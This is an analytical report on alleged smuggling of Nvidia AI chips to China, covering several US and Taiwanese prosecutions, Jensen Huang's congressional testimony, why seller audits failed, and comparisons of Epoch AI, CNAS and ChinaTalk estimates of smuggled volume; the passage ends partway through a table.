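After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu began using warehouses around New York City. O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, alleges that Gong hired workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with new ones reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. The company running the warehouse received orders that gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Its representative had seen the Nvidia markings during at least one inspection.

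A New York shipping company then declared exports of "adapters" to a freight facility near Toronto's airport. From 12 March until at least 13 May, it stated in its filings that no licence was required and left the product's export classification blank. The named exporter was a Colorado company, but when agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. The filing system accepted these declarations even though the blank field and the untraceable exporter were both warning signs. Agents believe that at least one such shipment carried Nvidia chips to Hong Kong.

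On 10 May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse from a source the complaints do not name. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two workers change the labels, and one of them told the agent it was for "export purposes". BIS removed the goods the next day.

The intended recipients thought the agent had stolen the chips. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), one of them offered him $1 million to return them, provided a team could inspect them first. Yuan allegedly supplied the six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his Virginia company. They checked the boxes on 27 May, and the money arrived in an account the government had set up. Three trucks came for the chips the next morning, and BIS formally detained everything. The detained goods included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards and 31 servers, and were worth about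 $30.3 million in total.

An employee of Yuan's company also told agents about 85 A100s stored in its office. BIS followed the chips, worth about $663,000, to New Jersey, where the destination on their paperwork changed from Germany to Taiwan, and detained them in June. In total, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Officials caught the Atlanta shipment from its papers, but the New Jersey finds depended on informants. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that BIS should be able to pay such informants.

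### Three other prosecutions

In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a Florida company, to buy GPUs for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* notes that, according to prosecutors, Janford never completed a property deal. Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two later attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, puts the payments from China at $3.89 million. A seller who checked Janford's business would have had good reason to ask why a property company needed data-centre chips.

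ALX Solutions opened in El Monte, California, in 2022, shortly after the first export controls. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced the arrests of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company, and accused them of exporting GPUs to China without licences. The complaint describes at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies did not appear to pay for the goods; the money came from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a single Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators could see the mismatch once they had both bank and export records, but a customs officer looking at a declaration sees only the stated recipient.

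The newest case involves much more money. In early October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who ran a California company called Earthmade Computer. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* puts the alleged value of the servers at more than $300 million, and Dennis reports $176 million in wire payments. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged exports to 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors say Lui sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). The case has not yet gone to trial.

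### What prosecutors have to prove

A criminal conviction requires proof of what the defendant knew or intended, as well as proof that a chip went to China. The smuggling law applies to people who act fraudulently or knowingly, and criminal liability under the Export Control Reform Act requires a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil fines without proving knowledge, which makes them easier to use against companies. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, for shipping $126 million of its machines to China through a Korean subsidiary.

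Most of the evidence of knowledge in the Houston case comes from messages. When a contact asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not mention China, he allegedly replied "Alright." Other messages are more ambiguous. After BIS took the goods, Yuan wrote that the company needed to work out its answer "based on the facts", and he later warned that altered documents would look suspicious. Fox treats the warning as a sign that Yuan knew his company was not the real customer, but a defence lawyer could present both messages as reluctance to lie. One of Gong's workers told agents that Gong had never explained why they were changing the labels.

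Washington's change of policy has also complicated the case. President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China on the day the Justice Department revealed the case. The defence argued that records of his deliberations might help prove innocence, and in June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that Hoyt had suggested he might dismiss the case if they refused. Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), and postponed the trial. Prosecutors argue that the chips needed a licence in 2025 and nobody had one. That is a strong legal argument, but jurors may still wonder how dangerous the exports were if the government later approved similar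 ones.

That dispute was about what prosecutors had to disclose, whereas excluding evidence stops a jury from seeing material that prosecutors already have. EconoTimes reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of five chip prosecutions, but does not say which one. Judges can exclude evidence if, for example, investigators obtained it through an unlawful search. Without the contents of a phone or a suspect's statement, prosecutors in a smuggling case could be left with shipping records that show where the chips went but not what the defendant knew. An acquittal would then be weak evidence about whether smuggling took place.

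### What broker cases reveal about smuggling

Prosecutions reveal details that are hard to get elsewhere, such as prices, routes, sources of money and the lies that sellers believed, but they are a poor guide to how common each method is. American investigators can most easily reach people, warehouses and bank accounts in the United States, so a scheme run entirely from Malaysia is less likely to reach an American court. The number of cases also depends on how many agents BIS has, and Gerut quotes a defence lawyer who says most investigations take years. A rise in arrests in 2026 may therefore reflect smuggling in 2023 or 2024.

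The sums in the charges cannot be added into a meaningful total. Dennis gets about $974 million across four cases by adding $510 million of diverted servers in the Super Micro prosecution, the $300 million alleged against Earthmade, Hao Global's $160 million and Janford's $3.89 million in payments. But most of Hao Global's $160 million was for chips it never paid for.

The cases against brokers also tend to trace the chips no further than the first Chinese buyer. Fortune Global is a logistics company, and the complaints do not identify who would have used the chips. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that quantities like Hao Global's may be going to research institutes or military users. Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Hsu's conviction does not settle that disagreement, because prosecutors had to prove an illegal export but not the chips' intended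 use.

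## The Super Micro and Megaspeed case: servers diverted through Southeast Asia

The accused in the largest chip-smuggling case so far include a co-founder of the supplier, whereas brokers like Hsu had to deceive a supplier from outside. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men, over servers that a company in Southeast Asia had bought for about $2.5 billion. In December, they added a Chinese businessman to the case and alleged that some of the orders were for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

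### The March 2026 indictment

Liaw was Super Micro's senior vice president for business development. The other defendants were Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors referred to the company only as a US manufacturer, but Super Micro confirmed that day that it had ties to all three and was not a defendant (Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026)).

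The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of the Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. The group then prepared false records to convince Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 would use the servers itself. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. There a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

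Until the last step, this looked like an ordinary sale in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, where such sales then needed no US licence. The final shipment needed a licence, which nobody had. The indictment lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and servers containing them, as controlled goods (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often describe the case as a plot to divert that full amount, but prosecutors have not said that all the servers reached China. They have given a figure for only one period, saying that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If an eight-chip server cost between $300,000 and $500,000, that sum would buy 1,000 to 1,700 servers, containing roughly 8,000 to 14,000 GPUs. Even the lower number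 is more than three times the roughly 2,200 chips that Hao Global probably got into China. At the same prices, the full $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs.

The group may have timed the $510 million in shipments to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule's licensing requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, and they would have made large sales to Southeast Asia harder. BIS dropped the rule that month, but the group could not have counted on that in April. The Justice Department did not cite the rule as a motive when it announced the charges.

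### Two inspections and the dummy servers

In August 2025, Super Micro audited the servers that Company-1 was supposed to be storing. Prosecutors say the servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors to find.

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the Commerce Department also planned a post-shipment verification of the servers for December 2025. In these checks, officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared by unpacking some of the same dummies in a rented warehouse, where surveillance cameras filmed them. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, attached these to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything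 in Super Micro's packaging.

The dummies may well have fooled Super Micro's auditors, but it is less clear that they fooled the government. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December 2026 that the Justice Department had been investigating the case for more than a year, so the investigation had probably begun by the time the Commerce Department visited.

### Sun's plea and Liaw's defence

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors. He admitted the three conspiracies in the March indictment, and a fourth count concerned obstruction of justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Tom's Hardware noted that any promise to cooperate remains secret. The eleven-month wait would suit prosecutors if they wanted Sun to testify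 first, but courts also delay sentencing for other reasons.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The jury is not allowed to treat Sun's plea as proof that Liaw took part, so the plea helps prosecutors mainly if Sun testifies. He could tell jurors who ordered the dummies and what Liaw knew about Company-1's customers. Prosecutors also have encrypted messages in which they allege the group discussed order sizes, delivery addresses in China and ways to mislead Super Micro's compliance team. If the messages are as explicit as prosecutors allege, and Liaw wrote or received them, they would be stronger evidence of knowledge than the ambiguous messages in the Houston case.

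Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the trial should begin in March 2027. No other report gives that date. Patel writes that the court moved the trial from November 2026 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be relevant to the defence. The charges added in December could delay the trial again.

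| Person | Alleged part in the scheme | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, US citizen | Directed Company-1's orders from inside Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, Taiwanese citizen | Worked with Liaw from the Taiwan office | At large |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, Taiwanese citizen | Worked with the brokers and prepared dummy servers | Pleaded guilty; sentencing in September 2027 |
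| Shuwei "Sam" Shao, Chinese citizen | Paid for servers and arranged shipment to China | At large |

The most serious charge, conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiracy to smuggle goods and conspiracy to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. China does not extradite its own citizens, so Shao is unlikely to be tried in the United States unless he travels abroad.

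Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). That statement does not cover Liaw, who was one of the company's senior leaders until the charges and has since left its board.

### Shao and the orders for Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced an earlier one and added Shao. He allegedly paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged for the servers to go on to China, and used his own companies to hide who had placed the orders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports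 that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

The new indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, though the company had faced questions in the press before, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. The indictment charges Shao, Liaw and Chang. It does not charge Megaspeed, or accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. Prosecutors allege that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while also helping to divert controlled technology, as quoted by Shalev (2026) in *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China*.

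They also say that some of Megaspeed's customers have ties to the Chinese military. If they can prove it, the case would be better evidence of military demand than the Houston prosecution, which did not identify the final users. But a tie to the military can be anything from ownership to a single contract, and it does not establish what a customer did with the chips.

Press reports put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion and its purchases at about 136,000 GPUs, or roughly $34,000 each. Nvidia counted about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the press total, would be worth about $1.7 billion at that average price.

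That gap is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that 50,000 chips went to China. Nvidia might have made its count before some deliveries arrived or without visiting every site. Megaspeed might have lawfully sold some chips to other companies or had them in storage. But 50,000 GPUs would fill about 6,250 servers, so an honest owner should be able to say where they are and produce invoices or shipping records.

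Megaspeed's line of business made it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was a legitimate cloud company or a smuggling front. Renting computing time to Chinese customers did not clearly need a licence before November 2026, so a cloud company could have Chinese clients, Chinese money and very large orders of Nvidia servers without breaking the law. A smuggling front's records would look much the same. The surest way to distinguish them would be to confirm that the servers were still in the data centre and working.

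The $4.6 billion and $2.5 billion figures may include some of the same servers, so adding them could count those servers twice. Prosecutors describe Company-1 as the buyer that gave Super Micro false records, and Megaspeed as a customer for which Shao placed orders through his own companies.

### Huang's evidence to Congress

In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Later that year, when journalists asked about Megaspeed, Nvidia said that its own checks had given it no reason to suspect the company. Huang's position had changed by December 2026, when he answered House lawmakers' questions behind closed doors for more than 11 hours and, two days later, on 3 December, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the committee's chairman, with regret,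 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

Huang changed his position less on Megaspeed. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," he wrote in his prepared testimony (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that recent press reports had raised further questions and that Nvidia was still investigating. He did not repeat Nvidia's earlier assurance that it had looked and found nothing wrong. He also testified that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list because Megaspeed would not open some boxes for inspection.

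These statements can all be true. Nvidia could have stopped supplying Megaspeed because it could not complete its checks, without concluding that the missing chips were in China. But a customer's refusal to open boxes supposedly containing servers is a strong warning sign, especially when the count is tens of thousands of GPUs short. It is hard to see why Huang would still have had much confidence in Megaspeed after that.

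Nvidia says it has always complied with the law. Huang said he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. His statement does not address what Nvidia should have suspected. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, which the authorities can infer from a company's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of the facts. Anyone bringing a case against Nvidia would therefore have to examine what its staff saw at Megaspeed, when they saw it and whether sales continued afterwards. Nobody has charged Nvidia with an offence.

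Huang also argued that smuggling is hard for Nvidia to control because the leak probably comes from its "customer's customer's customer". This fairly describes the Super Micro case. Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, which sold servers to Company-1, which allegedly passed them to buyers in China. His argument fits Megaspeed less well, because Nvidia knew that company by name, had counted its GPUs and was able to put it on a do-not-ship list.

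The senators also asked about Huang's affair with a woman who led Megaspeed until 2025. The affair matters for oversight because she ran a large buyer that Nvidia was supposed to be checking. Huang acknowledged that the relationship continued after Nvidia had stopped supplying the company, but said he had never given her confidential information. Even if his conduct affected no decisions, compliance staff may hesitate to challenge a customer whose head is close to their chief executive. Reporting such a problem directly to the board would put them in a stronger position.

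Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and the company has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. It has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Senators were not satisfied, and some raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The Senate committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

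### The Keelung indictment

Taiwan has begun prosecuting such cases too. Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, have brought an indictment over 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the case involves 1,040 GPUs, with the 8-bit processing capacity of about 2,400 H100s. The quantities in the Super Micro indictment are much larger, but the B300 is newer and more powerful than any chip prosecutors have named in that case.

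The case matters because much of the trade passes through Taiwan. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips there, and the servers in the Super Micro case stopped at Super Micro's Taiwanese facilities on their way to Company-1. American agents cannot make arrests or search warehouses in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. But Taiwanese prosecutors can question suspects and obtain shipping records without waiting for the suspects to travel to the United States.

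### Why inspection by the seller failed

Besides asking for a signed form, Super Micro sent staff to inspect the servers, which is more than many sellers do. Prosecutors say the visit still failed to reveal that the servers were gone. The most obvious reason is that the auditors' colleagues were allegedly working against them. Liaw sat on the board and ran business development, and Chang was a manager in the office closest to the customer. People in these jobs can vouch for a buyer, learn when an audit will take place and explain away an awkward finding. A compliance team that relies on sales staff for information about a customer has little protection if those staff lie.

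The auditors were also checking cases, labels and serial numbers, which are easy to fake. Anyone with a replica case and a genuine sticker can reproduce all three, as Sun and the other broker allegedly did with a hair dryer, so counting more boxes does not reveal which ones are fake.

A working server is much harder to imitate. Each data-centre GPU has an electronic serial number that software can read once the machine is on, and an inspector can compare it with the manufacturer's records. The inspector can also time a short calculation to check that the machine is as fast as it should be. Electricity use is another check. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 of them running at full power would need about 20 megawatts before cooling, enough for a small town. A customer really running that many would have a power contract and very large electricity bills.

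The auditors should have been suspicious to find the servers in a warehouse. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, and a cloud company earns nothing from a server in a box. A short delay is normal while a data centre waits for power or networking equipment, but the servers that allegedly went to China in April and May 2025 should have been in use, or close to it, by August. Company-1 needed to explain convincingly why so much expensive equipment was idle, and an inspector could have tested that explanation by visiting the data centre where the servers were supposed to go.

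Even a good audit would have come too late to recover servers already in China. Super Micro's inspection came about three months after the $510 million in shipments, and the Commerce Department's came about four months after that. If the auditors had opened a case in August and found it empty, they could only have stopped further sales and alerted BIS. An inspection soon after each delivery, before the seller releases the next batch, would limit the loss to one batch.

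Sellers also have a reason to accept a plausible answer from a customer. Company-1 accounted for $2.5 billion in sales over two years, and a supplier that finds a problem loses the customer and may expose itself to an investigation. An outside inspector who reports to the government has less reason to accept such an answer. Super Micro's auditors were not necessarily careless, and prosecutors describe them as victims of the deception.

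The audits still made the scheme more difficult. If the allegations are true, the group had to obtain thousands of replicas, rent space for them and move labels by hand, and this work left video that prosecutors can now show a jury. The arrests in March 2026 also disrupted the black market, and in November BIS required licences for exports to several Southeast Asian countries. Nvidia's do-not-ship list stops only new deliveries to Megaspeed from suppliers that follow it. It doesn't give Nvidia the right to search Megaspeed's premises or a way to recover GPUs that have already left them.

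## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled

There is no official public count of the AI chips smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, press investigations and the activity of Chinese dealers. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the total by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 466,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

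The group made two separate estimates and averaged them. One starts with chips that went missing outside China, and the other starts with chips on sale inside it. Both use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that the researchers built in, so the true figure could fall outside it if they chose even one range badly.

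### The alleged cases

The diversion estimate begins with a database of cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Three dealers in press reports | about 9,200 | about 9,200 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
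| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| Two very small sellers | 66 | about 21 |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the total in H100e. Both figures are inferred from other data, not counted from chips seen in China. The Super Micro entry converts Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases into 80,000 chips, which implies about $250,000 for an eight-chip server. That price is probably too low, which would make the chip count too high. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between the number of GPUs the company reportedly imported and the number Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites.

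Epoch AI therefore reduced the figures before using them. For Super Micro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China, because prosecutors allege that Company-1 had no room for so many servers and that most of them went there. For Megaspeed, it used a range from zero to all 50,000 chips. It then cut every figure by about 20% to account for false or exaggerated reports.

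A simple calculation using the middle of each range gives a result close to the simulation's. Three-quarters of Super Micro's total is about 106,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's is about 55,000, and the remaining cases add 30,000. Taking 20% off the sum of 191,000 leaves about 153,000 H100e of known smuggling.

### The detection rate

The next step is to account for undiscovered smuggling. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the trade, the true volume is four times the known volume. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25%. Its 90% interval is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

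The table divides the 153,000 H100e by three possible rates. The last column assumes that China had another 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, as Epoch AI's figures imply.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undetected (H100e) | Smuggled share of capacity in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 | 56% |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 | 34% |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 | 14% |

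The simulation produced a median of 530,000 for this side and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the range in the table. Almost all of that spread comes from the detection rate. If the rate is 10%, smuggling is China's largest source of AI chips, while at 80% it is a secondary source that the authorities have mostly uncovered.

Epoch AI based the 25% figure on estimates that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these crimes more like chip smuggling than the drug trade is, because chip smugglers also leave false invoices and bank transfers. Catching a repeat offender can also expose years of earlier shipments, so investigators may learn of many chips they could not have stopped.

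The comparison is still loose. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns and estimate what they usually miss, but no one inspects a random sample of exported servers. Enforcement resources are also small. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put smugglers' profits from three reported cases at about $140 million. BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

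A 25% detection rate would mean that smuggled chips equivalent to 459,000 H100s remain undiscovered. Smuggling that many would take more than four additional schemes of the size assumed for Super Micro, or about 260 the size of Hao Global. Several more schemes as large as the Super Micro one would be hard to hide, because few companies in Southeast Asia buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. Hundreds of small schemes seem more plausible, but they would need many brokers. The detection rate for chips may therefore be above 25%, even if investigators miss most smugglers.

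But cases take years to reach court, so some large ones may still be secret. The Earthmade arrest in October 2026 concerned exports from 2023 and 2024, and the case was not in the April database. At about $30,000 a chip, its alleged $300 million in servers would contain some 10,000 GPUs. Adding these to the database and again dividing by 25%, the assumed known share, would raise the total by about 40,000 before any discounts. But if the total already accounts for this case as hidden smuggling, the known share should rise instead and the total should stay the same.

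### Counting the dealers

For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts.

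The number of chips each seller handles is much less certain than the number of sellers. The model generally uses a 95% confidence range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, gives about 118,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000. Dealers would sell fewer than 8,000 chips a year at the low ends of both ranges and 1.8 million at the high ends.

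Epoch AI's model combines a market-wide change in sales volume with separate variation for each seller. Sellers' volumes partly move together, since they all lose sales if customs officers close a popular route. Treating sellers as independent would make the estimated range too narrow, because some sellers' good years would offset others' bad ones, while giving them all the same volume would make it too wide. The model also allows for much larger dealers during the H20 ban of mid-2025, when one company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth of chips.

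The estimate based on sellers' volumes has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It may be too high if dealers sell to one another, because the same chip is then counted in two sellers' volumes. Dealers also have a reason to exaggerate their stock to reporters who pose as customers or ask about their business. The estimate may instead be too low, because a dealer who supplies one large company and never advertises is unlikely to be counted.

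### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion side, which has specific quantities from indictments. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the other side's median of 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000, because the group averaged random draws from the two sides instead of averaging the medians.

For example, suppose each method gives 400,000, 500,000 or 900,000 with equal probability. Each method's median is 500,000, but the median of the averages of the nine possible pairs is 650,000, because one high result raises the average of any pair that includes it. Both of the real distributions have a few very high values, so averaging them has the same effect.

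It also narrows the interval, on the assumption that errors on one side are unrelated to errors on the other. That is only partly true, since several dealers appear in both sets of evidence. If both methods measure the same quantity, the best combined figure should lie between their medians, probably around 600,000. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the detection rate.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

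The CNAS estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, covers only 2024 and has a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips. They modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, a real cloud company buys large quantities from server makers and forwards some of them. As a rough check, they found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although they described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

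Aqib Zakaria extended that work to 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* He estimated that smugglers brought in 312,000 H100e that year and 452,000 over the two years. The table gives medians in thousands, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136 (17–772) | Uses CNAS | 169 (66–440) |
| Chips, 2025 | Not covered | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
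| H100e, 2024 | 103 (13–599) | about 140 | 159 (64–419) |
| H100e, 2025 | Not covered | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| H100e, both years | Not covered | 452 (194–1,345) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because the researchers assumed different mixes of chip models. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about 67% were H100s or H200s and most of the rest were A100s, each of which counts as less than a third of an H100. Epoch AI raised the share of newer chips to about 83%. Epoch AI's higher chip count explains a little under half of the 56,000 H100e difference between their figures, and its newer mix explains the rest.

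Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. It cited the Financial Times' reporting that B200s were widely available, the B200 shipments alleged in the Super Micro case and the large share of Blackwells among Megaspeed's missing GPUs. The newer mix of chips accounts for about 76,000 of the 168,000 H100e difference between the two estimates.

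ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e because it expected smugglers to choose mostly H100s and H200s. With CNAS's older mix, ChinaTalk's two-year total would be about 415,000 instead of 452,000.

The three estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and their sales largely from the CNAS work. The same news also affects them. Zakaria raised the lower limit of his 2025 estimate because of the Super Micro charges of March 2026, which moved his median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

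### The smuggled share of China's computing capacity

ChinaTalk estimated China's total capacity at 2.8 million H100e. Smuggled chips would make up 16% of that, compared with about a third in Epoch AI's estimate. The shares differ partly because ChinaTalk counted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of capacity | H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 |
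| Smuggled chips | about 452,000 |
| Domestic chips | about 904,000 |
| Remote access abroad | about 1,026,000 |

Without remote access, the smuggled share rises to 25%. Using 660,000 for the number of smuggled chips raises it to 33%, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The 33% share is more useful for judging how much of the hardware inside China arrived illegally, while the 16% share, which counts foreign data centres, is more useful for judging how much of the hardware Chinese developers can use was smuggled.

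A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, also estimated a total of about 2.8 million, based on the computing power that Chinese models seem to need. His estimate supports the total but is weak evidence for the number of smuggled chips, because an error in that number could be offset by an error in the larger estimate for remote access.

The share also depends on how the chips are used. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up a median of 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, but 6% of its capacity for running finished models. H20s account for much of that difference. They add little to a total measured in H100e, but the roughly 1.5 million China bought legally have more than twice the memory bandwidth of all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

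### Whether the two largest cases overlap

Epoch AI treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as different companies. Press reports had named Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* links the Super Micro scheme to OBON, a company in Thailand, which would also mean that Company-1 is not Megaspeed.

The December 2026 indictment makes the separation less clear because prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted him that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

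Super Micro replied that it had blocked Megaspeed that February and that Megaspeed was never its customer or an end user of its products. Ehsan (2026) notes in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* that this addresses direct sales but not servers sold through an intermediary. Megaspeed denies any connection with the case, according to Kommersant's *Megaspeed ответила на обвинения США по делу о поставках серверов Nvidia* (2026).

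Two cases can involve the same buyer but different chips. A chip would be in both database entries only if Company-1 bought it from Super Micro and Megaspeed then imported it in its own name. Servers that Company-1 sent straight to China on Shao's orders would not be in Megaspeed's import records, even if Megaspeed had wanted them. The Japanese order could be counted twice only if the servers passed through both companies, and the allegation that Liaw asked for the order does not establish that they were delivered.

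The effect on the total can be tested by repeating the earlier calculation with a 25% detection rate.

| Assumption | Known smuggling after discounts (H100e) | Diversion estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, as in the April estimate | 153,000 | 612,000 |
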